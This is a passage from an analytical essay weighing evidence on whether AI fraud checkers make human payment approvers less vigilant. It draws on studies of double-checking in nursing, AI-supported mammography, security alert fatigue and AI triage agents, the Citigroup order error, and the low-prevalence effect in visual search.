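In 2023, Cymek and colleagues replaced the first checker with a robot. They had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received boards that an industrial robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot only moved a webcam over the boards, and the researchers supplied the marks. These covered every defect on the first 240 boards but missed 5 of the 24 defects on the last 80. People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3.

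The pictures were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could also measure how people searched. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each picture, took about the same time, and said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people working with the robot were looking without properly taking in what they saw, as in the earlier life-support experiments. If approvers do the same, an organisation won't discover it by timing them or asking whether they are being careful.

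The robot experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem. Cymek and colleagues report a probability of 2.9% that chance would produce such a gap, but this seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a drop in performance. Counting gaps in either direction would roughly double the figure to 6%, above the usual 5% cut-off. People working alone had also spent about an hour finding defects without help, so practice as well as motivation may explain why they did better. In payment teams, individual feedback might therefore reduce loafing without making up for lost practice.

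*Lean back or lean in?* also describes an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, in which people filled gift bags alone, with a human partner or with a robot. Having a partner made no measurable difference to performance, although people working with the robot tended to report less effort. Participants probably loaf less in a laboratory because they know they're being studied. Robohub quotes one of the researchers behind the robot experiment, who says motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Accounts payable fits that description fairly well, but the experiments didn't measure it.

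McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) also tested independent checking, in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. They asked 198 people, working in pairs, to identify misrouted trains, and pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when matching information than when analysing it. Comparing an account number with the one on file is a matching task, but asking why a supplier would change banks just before a large invoice takes analysis. A second approver may therefore be better at catching a typing error than business email compromise.

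Even a blind second check, made without knowing the first result, leaves the earlier problem that both approvers may believe the same forged email.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have decades of experience with a similar rule. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, especially if the drug is dangerous. Like payment approval, this is a routine check that busy people repeat many times, usually finding nothing wrong.

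Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two nurses checking make fewer errors than one. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Across the studies that measured this, nurses double-checked 52% to 97% of doses. These findings are not strong evidence that double-checking fails.

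A larger study that year, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), distinguished "primed" checks from independent ones. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by asking "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" In an independent check, the second nurse works it out without that help. The study covered 298 nurses attending to more than 1,500 patients in children's wards, according to PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*. Primed checks were very common, but errors were no fewer or less severe than with a single nurse.

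*Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a summary of this research by the consultancy Human Reliability, reports that nurses followed the mandatory double-checking rule more than 90% of the time but checked independently in only 1% of cases. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, there were slightly fewer errors. One possible reason is that a nurse who asks for an optional check has a doubt, which the colleague knows to take seriously, whereas a compulsory second signature doesn't suggest that anything might be wrong.

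Most payment systems prime the second approver too. The screen shows the supplier, the amount, the account and the first approval, with a prompt to approve. If it also shows a green mark from an AI checker, the second approver has two earlier checks as reasons to expect a valid payment.

More recent work suggests that requiring a double-check doesn't ensure much checking. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses sometimes skip the check when the risk seems low or when they trust a colleague. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior one, and each checker may leave the responsibility to the other. Researchers often count a second signature as a completed check, but a signature is little evidence of how well the check was done. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven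 double-check steps, even though they were taking part in a safety exercise.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices defended the rule in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, replying to Koyama and colleagues that the existing studies are poor and that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses, although nurses may have double-checked in circumstances where a missed dose was less likely anyway.

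An Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, offers only weak support for more checking. Compared with units that double-checked the preparation of every drug, units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors. Units with no double-check had 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how readily they reported errors.

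Nurses at least have a prescription to compare with the dose, whereas a changed-bank-details fraud can pass every comparison with the purchase order.

### AI as a second reader of mammograms

Breast screening provides the best evidence that a person can work well after AI has checked. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram (breast X-ray), much like a two-person rule. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could do part of the second reader's job. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to double reading or AI-supported reading.

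The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. Most mammograms therefore no longer had a second reader.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with the trial's earlier figures for detection and workload, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

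| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | standard | 44% lower |

The drop in interval cancers could easily be chance. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading wasn't more than 20% worse on this measure, and it only just did, because the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The rise in the share of cancers caught is stronger evidence, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening and only partly from fewer appearing later. Some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill (overdiagnosis). *European Cancer Prevention Organization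 on cancer screening* considers this unlikely to explain the result, since most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

Still, the workflow with AI did at least about as well with far less reading. If radiologists had become careless whenever the AI gave a low score, many more cancers should have appeared between screenings. The result is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic view of human checking.

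The trial measured the workflow's catch rate, not how well the radiologists would have done if the AI had failed. Sánchez reviews smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop.

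There are several reasons to doubt that payment approval would do as well as MASAI. The most important is that fraudsters, unlike tumours, can adapt to the AI. A fraudster who learns which requests get a low risk score can design one that does, and under MASAI's arrangement only one person would then check it.

Radiologists are also specialists who may read hundreds of mammograms a week, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A budget manager approves invoices between other tasks and may never have knowingly seen a forged one. In the flight-simulator experiments described earlier, people monitored software much better when it was their only task.

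Screening programmes also learn about many of their misses, because a woman with an undetected cancer often develops symptoms and sees a doctor. Researchers can then check what the AI and the radiologist decided about her earlier mammogram. Organisations never discover some payment fraud, so they can't easily tell whether one approver plus AI is doing as well as two approvers did.

The task may matter too. In the trials that Sánchez reviews, AI helped doctors with well-defined detection tasks, such as finding growths in the bowel. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4, now an old language model, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Judging whether a supplier's explanation for a new bank account makes sense probably falls somewhere between these two kinds of task.

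### A third check or a substitute

A German study of breast screening helps separate the question of whether to add an AI checker to two approvers from the question of whether to let it replace one of them. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read mammograms from 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results. The AI then examined the same mammograms separately, and any case that a radiologist or the AI flagged as suspicious went to a meeting for a final decision.

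The two radiologists detected 105 cancers, and adding the AI raised the total to 115, an increase of 9.5%, partly because the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers. For example, the AI detected 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, while the average radiologist detected 7. Adding the AI also meant that the meetings had to discuss 861 more cases and the programme called back 149 more women, or about 86 more discussions and 15 more women called back for each extra cancer. Lehnen and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which AI as an additional reader increased detection.

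The case for AI as a third check is therefore fairly good, particularly if approvers decide before they see its result. They may still check less carefully because they know it is there. Suppose they react to the AI as Cymek's participants reacted to a partner, and each approver's catch rate falls by a quarter, from 50% to 37.5%. If misses are independent, the workflow will stop more fraud than it did without the AI only if people act on enough of the AI's flags to stop more than 36% of all fraud. Many models could probably reach that level against crude frauds, but perhaps not against tailored ones.

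Replacing an approver needs much stronger evidence. Lehnen and colleagues estimated that one radiologist plus the AI would have detected 111 of the 115 known cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, but this difference could easily be chance. The estimate also uses decisions that radiologists made when a second radiologist was reading the same mammograms and neither could see the AI's result, so it doesn't show how a radiologist would behave with the AI as the only partner. Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type, so the AI could catch more cancers overall and still miss some of the most dangerous.

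If the remaining approver's catch rate for payments fell by the same quarter, the AI flags that the approver acted on would have to stop 60% of all fraud just to match two careful approvers. The organisation would still lose some protection against dishonest insiders, which no mammography trial can measure. MASAI supports a more limited substitution, in which two people still check the riskiest cases and one checks the rest. A payment team that copied it would have only one person checking the most ordinary-looking payments, which good forgeries are designed to resemble.

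## Do false alarms teach approvers to ignore warnings?

An AI checker's flag stops a fraud only if somebody acts on it. But most flags are wrong, and an approver who has phoned fifty suppliers about honest invoices may ignore the next flag.

### Why most flags are false

The earlier example had one fraud in every 1,000 payments. Now suppose that fraud is rarer, and only 20 of the 100,000 invoices an organisation pays in a year are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate invoices. It therefore flags 16 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate invoices, so only 16 of its 1,016 flags (1.6%) are real. In general, if p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, c the model's catch rate and f the share of legitimate payments it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are real is

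pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

Even a model that caught all 20 frauds would raise the share of real flags to only 2%. For half its flags to be real, the current model could wrongly flag only 16 of the 99,980 legitimate invoices, about a sixtieth as many as it does now.

The argument that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two real break-ins. Even if a detector caught every break-in and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson believed that if most alarms were false, they would soon "teach" a security officer to ignore them all, even when there were few enough to investigate. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied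 on studies of people who run power stations, mills and ships.

On the invoice figures, approvers would be wrong to ignore the flags. A flag raises the chance of fraud from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 64. If the average fraud is $40,000, the expected loss on a flagged invoice is about $630, far more than the $20 cost of the check in the earlier example. But if 20 approvers share the flags at random, each gets about 51 a year, and about nine of the 20 will get no real fraud that year, so their callbacks will teach them only that flagged suppliers are honest.

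### An experiment with more and fewer false alarms

Layman and Roden (2023) tested the effect of false alarms directly in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They analysed the decisions of 51 volunteers, mostly students, who played junior security analysts. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, in less time than it takes to travel between them. Some alarms had innocent explanations, for instance a private network that disguised the user's location. Participants had a guide to typical travel times and risky locations, and decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst.

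Each participant judged 50 alarms. In one group, 25 of the alarms were false, and in the other group, 43 were false (86%). Participants did not know how reliable the alarms were and did not find out whether their decisions were right.

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms escalated (average) | 78% | 69% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
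| Time to judge all the alarms (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The typical participant caught about as many real alarms in either group, but average detection was nine percentage points lower with more false alarms. A difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so it isn't significant by the usual standard. But participants in the second group saw only seven real alarms each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop.

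The fall from 80% to 33% may be mostly due to the second group's higher share of false alarms. The first group was right about 75% of all alarms and 78% of the real ones, so it must have wrongly escalated roughly 28% of the false ones. At the same rates, someone who saw 7 real alarms and 43 false ones would escalate about 5.5 real and 12 false, and only 31% of their escalations would be right. The second group may therefore have judged each alarm about as well as the first.

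It did work more slowly, the opposite of what one would expect if false alarms made people careless. One participant reported escalating more alarms than seemed necessary "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

However, the session lasted under an hour. An approver may make callbacks for months and hear each time that nothing was wrong, but these participants got no such feedback. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what people learn from false alarms over time. Layman and Roden also suggest that detection may suffer only when real alarms are much rarer. In their experiment, one alarm in seven was real, compared with one in 64 in the invoice example.

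Earlier experiments that they summarise give more support to Axelsson. People who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of its alarms. If approvers likewise acted on only 1.6% of flags when 1.6% were right, a model that caught 80% of fraud would stop little more than 1% of it. That estimate extends the pattern well beyond the range tested, and the pattern probably wouldn't hold if flags were easy to check. When people couldn't check alarms, they tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them. When they knew a system was unreliable, they investigated its alarms more often. An approver with the supplier's old phone number on the screen is therefore less likely to dismiss a flag than one who has to search for the number.

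### What security analysts call a false positive

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have had this problem for decades. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

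The 99% figure is an impression, and most of these alarms were not mistakes by the software. Analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but the cause was legitimate. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, and their tools keep reporting it. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm.

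In payment approval, a supplier's genuine change of bank is a benign trigger. A better model given the same invoice would also flag the new account, so someone would still have to call the supplier back to confirm the change.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured alerts at a real security operations centre. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks and 49% had a legitimate business explanation. No payment team faces anything like that volume, but flags for real fraud could be nearly as hard to find if each approver also has another full-time job.

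Alahmadi and colleagues warn that tedious checking can lead to burnout and eventually desensitisation, though they can't tell from interviews how many attacks analysts miss as a result. Analysts who monitored other companies' networks tended to forward doubtful alarms rather than ignore them, because they feared looking incompetent or facing fines. An approver who has to explain a late payment to an angry supplier has an incentive to dismiss doubtful warnings.

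The best-known failure happened at Target, a US retailer, in 2013. Attackers put software on its network to steal customers' card details, and a $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm. Security staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues think the Minneapolis staff may have been sceptical of the tool, but that is a guess. The tool could also have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Most security centres avoid automatic responses because acting on a false alarm could disrupt the business. False alarms can therefore make staff doubt a tool's warnings and make managers unwilling to let it block anything.

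### The Citigroup trade

A trading error at Citigroup in London, two years before its $81 trillion credit, shows how much it matters whether people can dismiss a warning. On 2 May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. This created an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

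The trader did check the order, but looked at only one figure. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. That was the number the trader expected, apart from the minus sign.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all". Users can dismiss a soft warning, but a hard block stops the order regardless. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the rest of the list.

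| Control | Could staff dismiss or ignore it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 646 soft warnings | Yes | The trader overrode them with one click |
| 65 hard blocks | No | They stopped $248 billion |
| Confirmation window showing a total of about $196 billion | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Further automatic checks before trading | No | They stopped $7 billion |
| 284 alerts about large orders, sent to a monitoring desk | Yes | The desk did not escalate them |

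Hard blocks and other automatic checks stopped $255 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program meant to sell the shares gradually over the day. Other controls suspended 242 of the 284 individual share orders after selling had begun. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. The bank lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

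Fixed limits triggered the warnings without any AI, and the order was a mistake rather than fraud. The order had exceeded the limits, so the warnings weren't false alarms. The trouble was partly that the most useful information was missing or hard to find. The soft warning about the order's total value should have stood out, but because the data feed was down, it showed only a message that the total could not be found. The later confirmation window did show the total, and the trader accepted that too.

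This is good evidence that people dismiss warnings, but weak evidence that earlier false alarms taught them to. In *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, the law firm Linklaters suggests that letting traders dismiss a long list of warnings with one click may have trained them to do so. That is plausible, but Linklaters has no figures on how traders responded to earlier warnings.

The evidence for hard blocks is stronger. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had blocked orders above a set total value since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the incident.

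In the earlier formula, a hard block brings the share of flags that people heed close to 100%, but it also stops every legitimate payment that is wrongly flagged. If an organisation turned all 1,016 flags in the invoice example into hard blocks, it would hold up 1,000 legitimate payments to stop 16 frauds, and its managers might well switch the blocks off, as Target's staff did. Hard blocks therefore work best for rules that are rarely wrong, or where releasing a legitimate payment is quick.

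The choice of rule also matters. Citigroup's hard limit on each share order was $2 billion, which the FCA considered too high to be effective, and the bank cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. But no size limit would stop a forged request for the $40,000 that the city really owes the salt company. Blocking payments to a newly changed account until someone records a callback would be more useful against that fraud.

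### Using AI to remove false alarms

Better software can also reduce false alarms. In the larger experiment, the shop's fraud reviewers raised fewer of them when they saw the model's score. Each flag is much easier to take seriously if an approver gets five a month, one of them real, instead of fifty.

Security researchers have reported large reductions in false alarms and workload from using AI to handle alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, review 87 core studies of AI that filters, ranks or helps investigate alerts. One system cut false positives by 53% on a company's own records, and another cut analysts' workload by about 90%. However, only nine of the 87 studies used real data from security centres or tested a system in operation. The rest relied on public test data, simulations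 or other limited evidence. The reviewers had helped write four of the nine, and one of the other five measured alerts without testing any AI. Ndichu and colleagues say readers should treat the published results as upper bounds.

Language models can now investigate alerts, not just score them. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, recognised all 50 false alarms and 48 of 50 real attacks in one test. In a second, smaller test, it recognised all 30 false alarms and four of five real attacks. A model that made no mistakes on 80 false alarms could still misjudge about 3% of them in wider use, which matters when there are thousands. The larger test also contained a far higher proportion of real attacks than a security centre would normally see.

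AI agents did worse on harder tests. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The agents had to decide which records to search before closing or escalating each alert. Each of the five common designs they tried wrongly closed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

One reason was that the agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches found no records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An AI checker could make the same mistake with a fraudster's new bank account, which may have no complaints against it because nobody has used it yet. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors.

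Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system required stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. By those figures, it removed about 99% of the false alarms. All six systems used the same underlying model, so the design matters a great deal. But fraudulent invoices would probably vary more than these alerts, which came from a single four-day scenario in which 220 of the 225 attack alerts involved just two ways of probing a website.

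*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a simulated company network. A language model removed about 90% of the false alarms it was given, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Suppose a second model did the same to the flags in the invoice example. Approvers would see about 100 false alarms instead of 1,000, but only 9 to 11 of the 16 real flags. The share of real flags would rise from 1.6% to 8–10%, but five to seven frauds that the first model had caught would go through.

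Whether the second model is an improvement depends on how many real flags approvers ignored before. If they acted on all of them, the second model would make things worse. If they ignored half, they were stopping only eight frauds, so stopping 9 to 11 would be slightly better, provided that they now acted on every real flag they saw. An organisation would need to know how many its own approvers ignore before deciding whether to buy the second model.

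Limiting the model's authority can reduce the loss. In Canale's recommended design, fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to people, and the language model (Google's Gemini 4) decides only the rest. In three simulations, the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but it closed four attacks in three further simulations. The system still brought only about 60% of all attacks to analysts' attention, partly because its earlier stages missed some.

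### Flags that nobody examines

When an approver dismisses a flag, a record remains that someone saw it, and the second approver may still ask about it. If software suppresses the flag instead, the approvers see an ordinary payment. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review.

Citigroup had this problem too. A separate risk team was supposed to watch for disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA. The team emailed colleagues about the few alerts it saw 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. But showing people every alert doesn't guarantee that they will act. The monitoring desk received all 284 alerts about large orders and didn't act on them either.

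Suppression also tends to build up. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to a large public library of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alerts in certain circumstances. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the library's only defence against a type of attack.

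An old exclusion may still be sound, because a harmless program can behave the same way for years. But people add exclusions to solve an immediate problem, and removing one later requires finding out why it is there and whether the reason still applies. Suppose the city's model twice flags the salt company over harmless changes, and a clerk avoids more pointless calls by adding the company to a list of trusted suppliers that the model skips. Three years later, a criminal breaks into the company's email account and asks for a change of bank account, and the model doesn't flag the request because the company is still on the list.

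The organisation may mistake the suppression for a success, because its figures will show fewer false alarms whether the software has silenced flags on honest invoices or fraudulent ones. If the payment records then mark every closed flag as legitimate, a model trained on them will learn to give similar frauds a low score. Occasional spot checks may also miss the problem. In the invoice example, the second model would close about 900 flags, including the five to seven frauds. Someone who fully investigated a random 100 of those flags would have only about an even chance of finding at least one fraud.

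## Do people miss more fraud once a filter has made it rare?

An AI checker used as a filter makes fraud rarer among the payments approvers see. In the earlier example of 10,000 monthly payments, 10 of them fraudulent, the filter would send 60 payments, including 7 frauds, to a fraud reviewer. The approvers would then see 3 frauds in 9,940 payments, or about one in 3,300 instead of one in 1,000. A manager who approves 500 payments a month would come across a fraud every six or seven months instead of every two.

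People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Unlike complacency, it doesn't require the approver to trust the software, or even to know that it exists.

### Why rare targets are easier to miss

Psychologists explain the effect with signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell fraud from honest payments (sensitivity, written d′) separately from how much evidence they want before calling something fraud (the criterion). Suppose the suspicion a payment arouses averages 0 for honest payments and 2 for frauds, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Then d′ is 2, and an approver who queries every payment above 1.5 catches 69% of the frauds and needlessly queries 6.7% of the honest payments.

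Once fraud is rarer, each query is less likely to be worth the trouble, so it makes sense to demand more evidence. If the odds against fraud rise by a factor of k, the threshold that best balances missed frauds against needless queries rises by

ln(k) / d′

The filter raises the odds against fraud 3.3-fold, so the threshold rises by ln(3.3)/2, or 0.6, to 2.1. The approver now catches only 46% of the frauds that arrive and queries 1.8% of the honest payments, despite being as able as before to tell fraudulent payments from honest ones.

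People also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. An approver might check the supplier and the amount, then approve the payment without opening the email about the new bank account.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices.

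### From suitcases to email

In the founding experiments, Jeremy Wolfe's group cut the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Payment fraud is rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

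*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) reports the experiment closest to office work. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job involving sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy declined logarithmically, falling by roughly the same amount each time the attack rate halved.

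Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" to describe how people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. They also consider whether an attacker could cause this deliberately, targeting the person instead of the software. A lone fraudster would struggle to do that to a payment team because other criminals would keep sending forgeries.

The experiment varied the attack rate directly, so it is better evidence about rarity than about any particular filter. At the 1% rate, each participant saw only three attacks, so each person's score is a rough measure. Even 1% is about 33 times the rate that approvers see after the filter in the example.

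The effect may be weaker in payment approval, because approvers seldom learn that they have paid a fraudulent request. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. In one face-matching task they describe, people showed the prevalence effect only with such feedback. In some classification tasks without it, rarity had the opposite effect, and people counted more borderline cases as targets. Approvers might resemble the people without feedback. But every callback that confirms an honest supplier is also feedback, and it gives approvers a reason to be less suspicious.

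Some misses may also be easy to fix. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argue that people often notice a rare target but have already clicked "absent" out of habit, and can correct the mistake if given the chance. Letting approvers recall a payment for a short period would help with such slips. It would help less with inattention, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider the main cause of misses, based on an experiment with 60 people reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. A recall period also wouldn't help an approver who found the forged email convincing.

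### Do two people escape the effect?

Wolfe's group tested pairs of searchers in 2007. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that a pair missed no fewer rare targets than its better member did alone, because the two people tended to miss the same ones. Later results are mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which a second reader did reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

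The more recent paper *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice for a T among Ls. If the display caused a miss, the same person should have missed the T again. If misses were random, missing the T once should not have changed the chance of missing it again. The results lay only 20% to 30% of the way from random to certain repetition, so a second look would find many of the missed letters, which gives some reason for optimism about second checks.

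However, half of those displays contained a target, so this didn't test rare targets. The letters were also easy to recognise once found, whereas a well-forged invoice looks genuine even when an approver looks directly at it. Two approvers' misses therefore probably overlap more than these results suggest.

### A larger share of fewer frauds

Less fraud can get paid even when people miss a larger share of it. In 1,000 of the original visual searches, people would miss 35 of 500 targets when half the searches contained one, and 3 of 10 when 1% did. The number missed falls by more than 90% even though the miss rate rises from 7% to 30%.

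The table shows the same calculation for the 10,000 payments, using the thresholds above. The assumptions are that the frauds left by the filter are no harder to spot than the ones it removes, that a fraud reviewer stops all 7 flagged frauds, and that two approvers miss frauds independently.

| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds reaching the approvers | 10 | 3 |
| Share that each approver catches | 69% | 46% |
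| Honest payments that one approver queries | about 670 | about 180 |
| Frauds paid with one approver | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Frauds paid with two approvers | 0.95 | 0.87 |

With one approver, the filter halves the number of fraudulent payments made and prevents nearly 500 needless queries. Even if the approver checked nothing, no more fraud would get through than before, because the filter alone stops 70% of fraud and the approver stopped 69% without it.

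With two approvers, nearly all of the security benefit disappears, because both become less suspicious and their miss rates multiply. If each approver's catch rate fell slightly further, below about 44%, the organisation would pay more frauds than it did without the filter. This calculation assumes that the approvers miss frauds independently, which is the worst case for the filter in one respect, because it makes the original pair look very effective. If both always missed the same frauds, the second approver would add nothing and the figures would be 3.1 and 1.6, as for one approver. Real pairs fall somewhere between these two cases.

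People might also respond to very rare fraud differently than to the targets in most experiments. At the miss rates in the baggage game, players making 10,000 searches would miss about 8 of the 100 appearances of an item present in 1% of searches, and about 11 of the 15 appearances of an item present in 0.15%, so they would miss the rarer item more times in total. This comparison is crude because it uses different items and averages across whole groups of them, but it is a reason not to assume that making fraud rarer always reduces the number of cases people miss.

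The lower catch rate matters most if the filter fails. All 10 frauds then reach approvers who are used to seeing 3, and one approver catching 46% of frauds would approve 5.4 of the 10 instead of 3.1 until they became more suspicious.

### Losing the skill itself

The discussion so far has assumed that the approver's ability stays the same. Loss of skill is a separate problem, and probably a slower one to reverse. The effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen searches, as Chen and Howe note, so people can evidently change their criterion quickly. But an approver who has forgotten what a forged change of bank details looks like, or has never seen one, can't make up for that by becoming more suspicious.

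The best-known evidence comes from the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. After the centres introduced AI, the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell by 6 percentage points, though the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. The Hospitalist reports that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to use AI or not during that period, so doctors weren't choosing which patients got it.

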